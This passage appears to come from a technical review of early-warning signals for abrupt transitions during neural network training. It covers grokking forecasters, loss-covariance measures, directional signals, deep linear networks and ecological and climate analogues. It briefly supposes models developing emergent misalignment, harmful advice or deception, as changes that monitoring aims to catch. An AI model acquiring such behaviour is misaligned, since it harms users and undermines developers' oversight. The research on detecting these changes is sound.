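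Yang interprets the crossing as the point at which a network becomes eligible to generalise. The network then waits near an unstable state until weight decay drives it away. Across six levels of weight decay, the delay was roughly proportional to

(weight decay)^−1.23.

It grew from 8,900 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 to about 147,000 at 0.1. The fit is less exact than Yang says (within about 10 per cent at every level). At a weight decay of 0.2, it predicts about 65,000 steps, while the observed mean was about 88,000.

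Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict whether and roughly when a network will grok. In these experiments, however, only the weight decay helps predict when. The ratio passes 1 at about the same step in every run with p = 97 and the standard training share, so adding it to the formula changes nothing. The result is closer to Aoyama and colleagues' equation for induction heads, which predicts when they form from the training settings alone. Yang also treats the delay law as an empirical finding about this task, since the theory of the probe does not predict it.

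The claim that networks without weight decay never grok needs a longer test, because the three controls may have been stopped too early. Stopping every run at 50,000 steps would also have made grokking look impossible at a weight decay of 0.1, where it came on average almost 100,000 steps later. Xu reports a run without weight decay that grokked at step 41,700, and Power and colleagues' network began to generalise without it after about 100,000 steps.

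In other networks, no crossing can be observed because the ratio is already above the critical value before training begins. Yang found this in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in the hidden states of a Pythia language model when measured directly. The ratio may be more useful for detecting *representation collapse*, in which a network's hidden states become nearly identical. Collapse directly reduces the variance from which the ratio is calculated, so the ratio should respond to it. In an image model whose representation collapsed gradually, the ratio changed eight epochs (passes through the data) before cluster accuracy did. However, detecting collapse is a much narrower task than warning of an unfamiliar ability.

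### Losses that move together

The *spectral heat capacity* is based on the idea that a new ability should affect many examples at once. A researcher chooses a probe set and regularly records the loss on each example during training. She then computes the covariance matrix of these losses over a sliding window of recent measurements. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues.

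Suppose the probe set has four examples whose losses each fluctuate with variance 1. If they fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the spectral heat capacity is 0. If they rise and fall together perfectly, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and it is 3. A companion measure, the *participation ratio*, estimates how many independent directions of fluctuation matter:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares).

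It is 4 when the losses are independent and 1 when they move together. Proponents suggest that the order in which the two measures change can indicate whether one direction dominates from the start or several become active first.

The signal takes little compute because it needs only the losses of the probe examples at successive checkpoints. A developer could use it during a run, since the window can consist entirely of past data. But the spectral heat capacity can rise for other reasons. If every fluctuation doubles in size, the eigenvalues grow fourfold and their variance sixteenfold, with no change in how closely the examples move together. A higher learning rate could have this effect.

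Ordinary gradual learning is a more serious problem, because it can produce a strong signal when nothing abrupt has happened. Suppose 100 probe examples have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and all their losses fall steadily by 0.1 over the window. The noise alone gives eigenvalues of 0.0001. The shared decline adds about 0.083 to one of them, making it more than 800 times as large as the others. Removing the trend from each window would help, but it could also remove part of the change the researcher wants to detect.

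Proponents say that, with almost no tuning, the signal preceded transitions in deep linear networks, as well as grokking, induction-head formation and emergent misalignment. They chose transitions they could reproduce and date, so the result concerns known changes. Howe notes that Hennick and Corlouer derive the indicator in four settings but report no lead time, calibration, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler baselines.

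The emergent-misalignment claim also depends on which event one tries to predict. The internal peak and the misbehaviour that Rao and colleagues measured did not coincide, so a signal could come before one but after the other. The limits of probe sets described earlier also apply.

### Can it warn of a first-order transition?

Proponents also say that first-order transitions give no early warning, with a partial exception for nucleation. But they claim the spectral heat capacity detects another kind of first-order transition, in which a network finds a narrow valley in the loss landscape and then moves along it. They argue that the losses start to fluctuate together before the network has moved far enough along the valley for the ability to work.

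A very small linear network shows how this is possible. It has one input and two weights, a and b, applied one after the other, so it multiplies the input by p = ab. The correct multiplier is 1. If the weights start equal and training is continuous, p follows

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p).

Starting from 0.0001, p reaches 0.01 after 2.3 time units and 0.5 after 4.6. At 2.3 units, the loss has fallen by only about 2 per cent, so a sufficiently sensitive measure could detect the change well before most of the loss disappears.

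But the process began at the start of training, and the measure detects its early growth. In the terms used here, this is online detection of a transition in progress. The measure has a positive lead if the event is the later fall in loss, and no lead if the event is the moment the network finds the valley. The proponents' two statements are compatible only if we distinguish the two events.

The example also has no second basin and no barrier. The state at p = 0 is unstable from the start, so any small positive p grows. Even if the signal predicted the transition in such a network, that would not show that it can predict a jump out of a steep basin. The claim that first-order transitions never give warning is also too strong, for the reasons given in the discussion of spinodals.

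### What happened in 466 grokking runs

Howe tested forecasters on 466 grokking runs before turning to induction heads. In some runs, transformers learned modular arithmetic, and in others, simpler networks learned to recognise handwritten digits in a setup that made them generalise late. Many runs included an intervention, such as holding the overall size of the weights constant. These interventions changed when grokking occurred by up to a factor of 100, so a forecaster could not succeed just by learning when networks usually grok.

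The most impressive result came from a label-free probe of the spectrum of the network's representations, which had a lead of 34,200 steps in the validation runs. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new runs, where it raised false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong internal structure and would not generalise. Closer analysis showed that, within individual runs, the probe had largely detected the intervention.

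An intervention that changes both the representations and the time of grokking can make a probe seem to forecast grokking when it only detects the intervention. Suppose the intervention alters the spectrum within a few hundred steps and also makes the network grok at step 35,000. A probe that responds to the altered spectrum will go off more than 34,000 steps early in every such run. But it will also go off in treated runs that never grok, and it can't predict which of two treated runs will grok first. Revealing the error therefore requires treated runs that never grok or comparisons among runs that received the same treatment.

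Forecasters that used more specific measurements did better as long as training stayed similar. For the digit task, Howe built a forecaster from several features suggested by earlier work on the mechanism of grokking. On held-out seeds, its median lead was 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay, and it gave no false alarms in structurally blocked runs. In a later test with predictions recorded beforehand, the median lead was 18,000 steps on new runs, which included a fixed weight size new to the forecaster.

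The forecaster failed when Howe fitted it only on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions. It had learned to use weight size to rule out false alarms, but the interventions held weight size at values where ordinary runs never generalise. As a result, its median lead time fell to zero, as did that of a rule based on weight size alone.

A simpler probe of what the representations contained still gave warnings 4,400 to 16,400 steps ahead under the changed conditions, but it was vulnerable to false alarms in networks that made visible progress without ever generalising. The extra measurements that prevented those alarms stopped working when training changed, which Howe calls a trade-off between robustness and false alarms.

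Howe reduced the conflict by combining the simple probe with a range of weight sizes in which generalisation should be possible, taking that range from earlier experiments instead of fitting it to the new data. The combined rule kept a median lead of 12,400 steps, about 53 per cent of the delay, and missed no events. But it is no longer a general warning for an unknown transition, because designing it required understanding how weight size affects grokking.

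Thresholds fitted on either task also failed on the other. On modular arithmetic, no forecaster stayed within the 5 per cent false-alarm limit, because some blocked networks showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before grokking. A threshold high enough to prevent alarms on the blocked runs would also prevent the useful ones. These failures are more informative than the large leads in the earlier studies, because Howe included the kind of run most likely to mislead a monitor.

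### Grokking indicators in runs that do not grok

A small change to the training data can produce such runs. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained the usual kind of transformer on addition modulo 97, with half the table held out. In one experiment they always put a + b and b + a on the same side of the split, without changing the network, optimiser, settings or amount of training data. Held-out accuracy remained low across ten seeds and different splits of this kind.

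The new split gives the network less information than the same number of randomly chosen entries. A random split has about a 75 per cent chance of putting at least one of a + b and b + a in the training set. The new split keeps both on the same side, which lowers the chance to 50 per cent. A network that learns only that the order of the numbers doesn't matter can answer about half the held-out entries in the random split, but almost none in the new one.

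Tian and colleagues then looked for three signs that researchers associate with grokking. One was the *slingshot effect*, a pattern of sudden spikes in the training loss. The spikes also appeared in the runs that never grokked, so a developer who treated them as a warning would have raised a false alarm. Thilak and colleagues had already found spikes without grokking on other datasets and settings, but Tian and colleagues changed only the split.

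Another sign was the dominance of a few frequencies in the network's calculations, which Nanda and colleagues had linked to the circular algorithm. Some frequencies did become stronger than others, but the concentration was much weaker than in successful runs. A rise alone therefore shouldn't be treated as progress. A monitor that requires strong concentration might still distinguish successful runs from unsuccessful ones, although it could give less advance warning.

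The last signal was the size of the training set, which some researchers say must exceed a critical value. Both experiments used the same size, so the number of examples could not distinguish them. Tian and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the task the examples cover after accounting for the task's symmetry. This works for addition because its symmetry is known, but for an unfamiliar ability, a developer may not know which examples are effectively duplicates.

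These ten runs do not prove that grokking is impossible with the new split. Power and colleagues found that removing even a small share of the data could greatly delay generalisation, so some of the networks might generalise much later. Grokking also returned gradually when Tian and colleagues reduced the share of pairs kept together from 100 towards 70 per cent. Researchers could therefore test label-free signals more strictly by fixing an alarm rule, varying only the share of pairs kept together, and checking whether the alarms become rarer as grokking disappears. This would test both the commutator defect and the precision ratio without a change in weight decay, which separates successful runs from controls in several of the earlier experiments.

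## Whether a warning can say what is about to change

Suppose a label-free signal passed this test, and its alarms became rarer as grokking disappeared. A developer who got an alarm in a new run would have good reason to expect a change, but she would also need to know which one. She would welcome an ability to continue repeated text, but a habit of giving harmful advice would be a reason to stop the run.

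A simple argument suggests that no general signal can identify what is about to change. Under steady noise, a rise in variance indicates that recovery has slowed. The formula linking the two is the same for a fish stock, a climate and a neural network, and it contains nothing about the state that comes next. The same variance can precede many different changes, so it can't be used to determine which one is coming.

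Conventional warning signals may fail to distinguish a coming jump to a distant state from the onset of oscillations, according to *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals* (Bury, Bauch and Anand, 2020). Chekroun and Lucarini add that such signals do not show which part of a system is losing its resilience.

The argument holds for any single number but not for a signal made up of many numbers, because two changes with the same variance can still differ in the other numbers.

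### Numbers and directions

In a hypothetical example, networks A and B share a probe set of two arithmetic questions and two translation questions. In each network, the loss on every question has variance 1. In network A, the two arithmetic losses are perfectly correlated, while the translation losses fluctuate independently. In network B, the translation losses are perfectly correlated and the arithmetic losses are independent. Both covariance matrices have eigenvalues 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the networks have the same spectral heat capacity, 0.5, and the same participation ratio.

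The two networks have different eigenvectors. In network A, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 gives equal weight to the two arithmetic questions and none to the others, and in network B it does the same for the translation questions. A developer who computes the spectral heat capacity already has the covariance matrix, so finding the eigenvector takes little extra work.

An eigenvector of this kind is a *directional signal*. Other examples are the combination of animal populations that recovers most slowly from a disturbance, and the combination of weights along which a network's current state is losing stability. A directional signal supports a forecast only if the system later moves in that direction, which theory guarantees for one kind of neural network.

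### Deep linear networks

A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear operation between them. The product of the matrices is also a matrix, so the network can only represent linear rules. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that adding a hidden layer nevertheless greatly changes how a linear network learns. Saxe and colleagues (2013) solved the equations that describe this learning in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

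The solution starts from the matrix of correlations between the inputs and the correct outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent *modes*, each with an input pattern and an output pattern (its singular vectors) and a strength s (its singular value).

For example, suppose a network with one hidden layer has to learn five properties of four things, with +1 for yes and −1 for no:

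| | Elephant | Mouse | Oak | Daisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Eats | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Has a mouth | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Has muscles | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Is large | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If each thing has its own input symbol, this table is the correlation matrix. It has two modes. One separates animals from plants and has strength 4, because four properties share this pattern. The other separates large things from small ones and has strength 2.

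If u is the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far, then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. While u is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so stronger modes grow faster. It then levels off at s. A mode that starts at strength u₀ reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

With u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the animal–plant mode gets there at about 1.04 and the size mode at about 1.90.

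| Time | Animal–plant mode, share of final strength | Size mode, share of final strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 2.7% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 17% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 92% |

The network thus learns the modes defined by the singular vectors, at times determined by the singular values. A researcher could also find the first mode by inspecting the network early in training. At time 0.5, the squared error has fallen by only about 2 per cent, but the animal–plant mode is already seven times as strong as the size mode in the product of the weight matrices.

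Computing the modes for this forecast requires all the inputs and all the correct answers. The simple formula also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the initial weights are small and arranged so that the modes do not interfere with each other.

The order in which modes are learned also depends on their starting strengths. If the size mode started at 0.1 instead of 0.001, it would reach half its final value at 0.74, before the animal–plant mode. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many abilities, so the strongest pattern in the new data may not be the next one the model learns.

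Researchers have extended some of this theory to nonlinear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* uses modules built from linear networks to analyse networks with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. But the linear theory gives no comparable list of modes for a transformer trained on ordinary text, so a developer would have to find the direction from measurements during the run.

### Which species will disappear

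Ecologists have tested whether a measured direction can predict the outcome of a collapse. In *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse* (2019), Lever, van de Leemput and colleagues simulated communities of plants and pollinators that depend on each other. They gradually changed how much each species benefited from each partner until the community became unstable. Some species then died out, while others declined or became more common.

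Lever and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the pollinator numbers in a moving window of past data to find the line along which the community fluctuated most. They then measured whether the fluctuations stretched further to one side to predict which way the community would move along that line. This gives each species a score, and a negative score predicts a decline.

A prediction counted as accurate if fewer than 1 per cent of random directions would have been as close to the actual change and the fluctuations also stretched the right way. Nearly 100 per cent of predictions were accurate without competition between species, compared with about 50 per cent in the most competitive communities tested.

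The criterion is looser than it sounds, because with ten species a predicted direction can be more than 40 degrees off and still be closer to the actual direction than 99 per cent of random ones. But in an example that Lever and colleagues show in detail, the scores are nearly proportional to the changes that followed.

A direction stops being informative when competition is strong. When competition was also uneven, it often led to oscillations or more complicated behaviour. In the most competitive communities, chance determined the final state in about 60 per cent of cases, so repeating the same simulation could lead to a different outcome.

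With weak to moderate competition, the whole community sometimes collapsed when the scores had indicated a smaller loss. Lever and colleagues suspect that the scores correctly identified the first species to disappear, whose loss then caused the others to collapse. A warning in a neural network could fail in the same way, because a signal that identified the previous-token head would not by itself show that induction was likely to follow.

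Measuring the direction too early can also be misleading, because in these simulations it typically turned towards the future state only when the community began to lose resilience rapidly. Finding the direction also requires monitoring every species, and the predictions were less accurate with short records.

Even a perfectly measured direction can point to a species other than the one about to collapse. In Boerlijst and colleagues' predator–prey model, recovery slowed almost entirely in the number of juvenile prey, although the predators were about to collapse. Lever and colleagues expect their method to work best where species reinforce each other's growth or decline, and they tested it only in simulations.

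### Which type of bifurcation is coming

Another approach is to predict what type of transition is coming. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network to recognise three types of bifurcation: the fold and the transcritical, both discussed earlier, and the *Hopf*, in which a steady state gives way to oscillations.

Bury and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of time series from random two-variable models, some approaching one of the three bifurcations and others approaching none. They gave the classifier only data from before the transition. On simulations held out from training, its F1 score was 88.2 per cent for series of 1,500 measurements and 84.2 per cent for series of 500.

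The classifier also usually identified the right type in data from systems it had not trained on, including climate records and sediment cores. It did worst on a heated tube in which the air begins to oscillate loudly. There it chose the correct type, a Hopf bifurcation, only slightly more often than a fold.

The success is surprising because a fold and a transcritical bifurcation can look identical at any one moment. Let ε be the distance from the stable state. In the simplest equation for each type, ε follows

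dε/dt = −kε − ε²,

so for the same recovery rate k and the same noise, the fluctuations are the same too. The difference is in the trend. If the driver moves steadily, k² falls along a straight line before a fold, while k itself does before a transcritical bifurcation. A Hopf bifurcation is easier to distinguish because disturbances start to swing back and forth. Bury and colleagues suggest that their classifier uses subtle features of the fluctuations, but they did not test which features it relies on.

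Although the two types have the same equation, a fold often leads to a jump to a distant state, while a transcritical bifurcation usually leads to a smooth change. Knowing the type would therefore help a developer judge whether to expect a jump.

Because training proceeds in discrete steps, neural networks can also lose stability in ways that this classifier did not cover. In the update rule used earlier, x_new = (1 − ηc)x + ηg, the autocorrelation is 1 − ηc. If the learning rate η or the curvature c is large enough to bring ηc close to 2, the autocorrelation approaches −1, and the weight overshoots its target by almost the same distance at every step. A monitor that checks only for rising autocorrelation would miss this. In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the five basic bifurcations of systems that change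 in discrete steps, and tested it on data that included recordings from chick hearts.

*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, by other researchers, uses a similar approach to predict where a system will tip. It covers the same three types of transition as the 2021 classifier.

Knowing the type of bifurcation is not enough to tell us what new ability a neural network will gain. Learning to add and learning to deceive could both begin with a fold. Bury and colleagues note that in ecology, too, a fold can lead to a collapsed ecosystem or to a healthy one. Their classifier also can only assign a series to the categories it was trained on. To handle unfamiliar transitions safely, it would need another category for series that resemble none of them.

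### When noise chooses the branch

In some transitions, a researcher can predict the line along which a system will change but not which end it will reach. For example, a magnet that cools without an external field can end up magnetised either up or down. Near the critical temperature, its fluctuations grow along the up–down line, so a researcher can identify that line in advance. But the fluctuations grow equally in both directions, so the method that Lever and colleagues used can't distinguish between the two ends, and random noise determines which one the magnet reaches.

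A slight bias makes the branch partly predictable. Suppose that x = 0 has just become unstable and that x follows

dx = (rx + h) dt + s dB,

where r is the growth rate, h the bias and s the strength of the noise. The chance that x ends up on the positive side is

Φ( h√2 / (s√r) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With r = 1 and s = 0.1, no bias gives 50 per cent, a bias of 0.01 gives 56 per cent and a bias of 0.07 gives 84 per cent. The forecaster would have to measure h accurately while noise obscures it.

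Many such forks in a neural network make no practical difference. For example, two hidden units could swap roles without changing how the network behaves. The choice of branch matters when two rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on other inputs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed could then show the same warning but learn different rules.

If the competing states are not symmetric, rare excursions can indicate which state the system will move to. Chekroun and Lucarini examined each year's highest and lowest global mean temperatures in their climate model as the model approached the switch from the warm state to the frozen one. Extreme cold became less sharply limited and more persistent than extreme warmth, as one would expect if the cold excursions were heading towards the frozen state.

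Even then, the initial direction does not determine the end state. During a transition in the same model, the temperature difference between low and high latitudes rises well above its value in either the warm or the frozen climate, so extending the early rise in a straight line would give the wrong final difference. A small local change to the rule for how ice reflects sunlight added two more folds to the model, which changed the set of climates it could settle into. Fluctuations close to the warm state may give little indication of such distant features. This difficulty does not arise in a linear network, because the data determine how large each mode grows.

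### The feature lottery

Yang found a case in which chance seems to partly decide the outcomes, which become partly predictable soon afterwards. The study used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few *features* from a large set. Researchers use these features because people can often interpret them; for example, one might respond mainly to verbs.

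According to Yang's theory, the features start out in a symmetric state. When that state becomes unstable, each feature takes a direction that depends on the noise in its initial weights. Yang calls this the *feature lottery* and tested how early one could predict which features would end up easy to interpret.

In the main experiment, Yang trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features for 20,000 steps on the activations of a finished Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Yang measured each feature's *purity*, the share of the most common part of speech among the 100 tokens that activated it most, and ranked the features by purity at step 1,000, or 5 per cent of training. By the end of training, the top tenth in that ranking had an average purity of 0.82, and the bottom tenth had 0.47. A random set of tokens would score about 0.22.

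A better comparison is with features chosen without the ranking. In one of the three runs, these had an average final purity of 0.58, compared with 0.80 for the top tenth picked early. The rank correlation between early and final purity was 0.41, so early rank accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in final rank. A second type of autoencoder gave a similar result in a single run, with a final purity of 0.64 for the top tenth and 0.39 for all features.

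The ranking was not available before the transition, whose onset Yang places at step 261. The correlation between current and final purity was only 0.06 at step 178, 0.16 at the onset and 0.31 by step 464. The result is therefore a forecast of how a transition will turn out, made long before purity reaches its final value but after the transition has begun.

The ratio that Yang uses to detect the transition needs only the hidden states, but computing purity requires a part-of-speech label for every token. Purity also does not identify what a feature represents. A feature that responded to nouns at step 1,000 and to verbs at step 20,000 would count as a success if it was equally pure both times.

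Finally, the language model did not change during the experiment, and the autoencoder was only learning to describe the model's existing activity. The lottery therefore shows that partial information about individual features can become available early, which a single number for the whole network would have hidden, but not that one could predict which concepts a language model will acquire.

### From a direction to a capability

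If a developer has found a direction and the network keeps moving along it, she still has to work out what the direction means for the network's behaviour. The example of the elephant, mouse, oak and daisy shows how this can fail even in a linear network.

In that example, each of the four things contributes equally to both modes, so the losses on all four fall by the same amount when the network learns to separate animals from plants, and again when it learns about size. A monitor that recorded one loss per thing would show the same direction both times, with equal weight on all four. A monitor that recorded one loss per property would easily distinguish the two changes, because the losses on the first four properties would fall together and the loss on size would fall later. The choice of measurements can therefore hide the meaning of a change even when the change is visible. A change that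 affects no probe would not appear in either record.

Directions in the weights are harder to interpret because individual weights rarely have a known function. A developer could push a copy of the checkpoint further along the direction and test how it behaves. This might reveal the coming ability early, but a large push could also produce a network that training would never reach. When Xu pushed networks along the direction of the commutator defect, the effect depended on the task, and on SCAN a large push prevented grokking.

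One part of a network can also support several abilities. In terms of Howe's trap, someone could have correctly identified the previous-token head and still been wrong about what the network would use it for.

When the outputs have already begun to change, a developer can describe the change in ordinary terms and check how much of it the description covers. Arnold and Lörch propose such a decomposition in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025). The idea can be illustrated with the divergence D, used earlier to compare a model's outputs at different checkpoints. Suppose that a model's replies fall into four groups:

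| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned and long | 80% | 30% |
| Aligned and short | 20% | 40% |
| Misaligned and long | 0% | 10% |
| Misaligned and short | 0% | 20% |

For all four groups, D is 0.297. It is 0.176 (59 per cent of the total) if one records only whether a reply is aligned, and 0.167 (56 per cent) if one records only its length. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the two changes overlap. A developer who measured only alignment would know that 41 per cent of the change remained unexplained, but not that it concerned length.

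This calculation helps check whether a named change accounts for everything that changed. The name alone can mislead, since a change in alignment may come with an equally large change in style. But the calculation requires outputs from before and after the change, so it cannot forecast a transition, only describe one that has begun. For real language models, the total change is also hard to measure because the number of possible replies is enormous.

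### What each kind of answer requires

Whether a warning can identify the coming change therefore depends on how specific the answer has to be.

| What the warning identifies | What this requires | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| That something will change | A signal that precedes many kinds of change, and runs without a change to measure false alarms | Critical slowing down, when its premises hold |
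| Where it will change | Measurements of many parts of the system, disturbances that reach the weakening part, and enough data to find the direction | Lever and colleagues, in simulated communities |
| Which known kind of change | Earlier examples of each kind, and a category for changes that fit none of them | Bury and colleagues for bifurcation types, Howe for induction |
| Which new capability | A way to translate a direction into behaviour without an earlier example | Deep linear networks, given all the correct answers |

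A method can warn of a specific change without being able to warn of changes in general. Howe's alarm gives advance warning of a known ability, but it would not respond to most other changes. A developer concerned about a particular danger may do better to build such an alarm than to wait for a general signal that she can interpret.

Nobody has shown that a warning can identify a new capability in a realistic language model, but researchers could test it. They could prepare training runs in which one of eight abilities develops, and give a second team only the directional signal recorded before the change. That team would write down which ability it expected before anyone tested the model's behaviour. If the abilities were equally likely and the runs independent, a team that guessed would be right one time in eight, and would get five or more of ten runs right only about 0.4 per cent of the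 time.

Such a test would still supply a list of eight possibilities, which a developer facing an unfamiliar change does not have. She would have to guess from the direction what is changing, then write a new behavioural test to check her guess. For example, if the losses on a dozen tax questions began to fall together, the model might be learning tax law or the answer format that the questions share. Tax questions in a different format would help her find out which.
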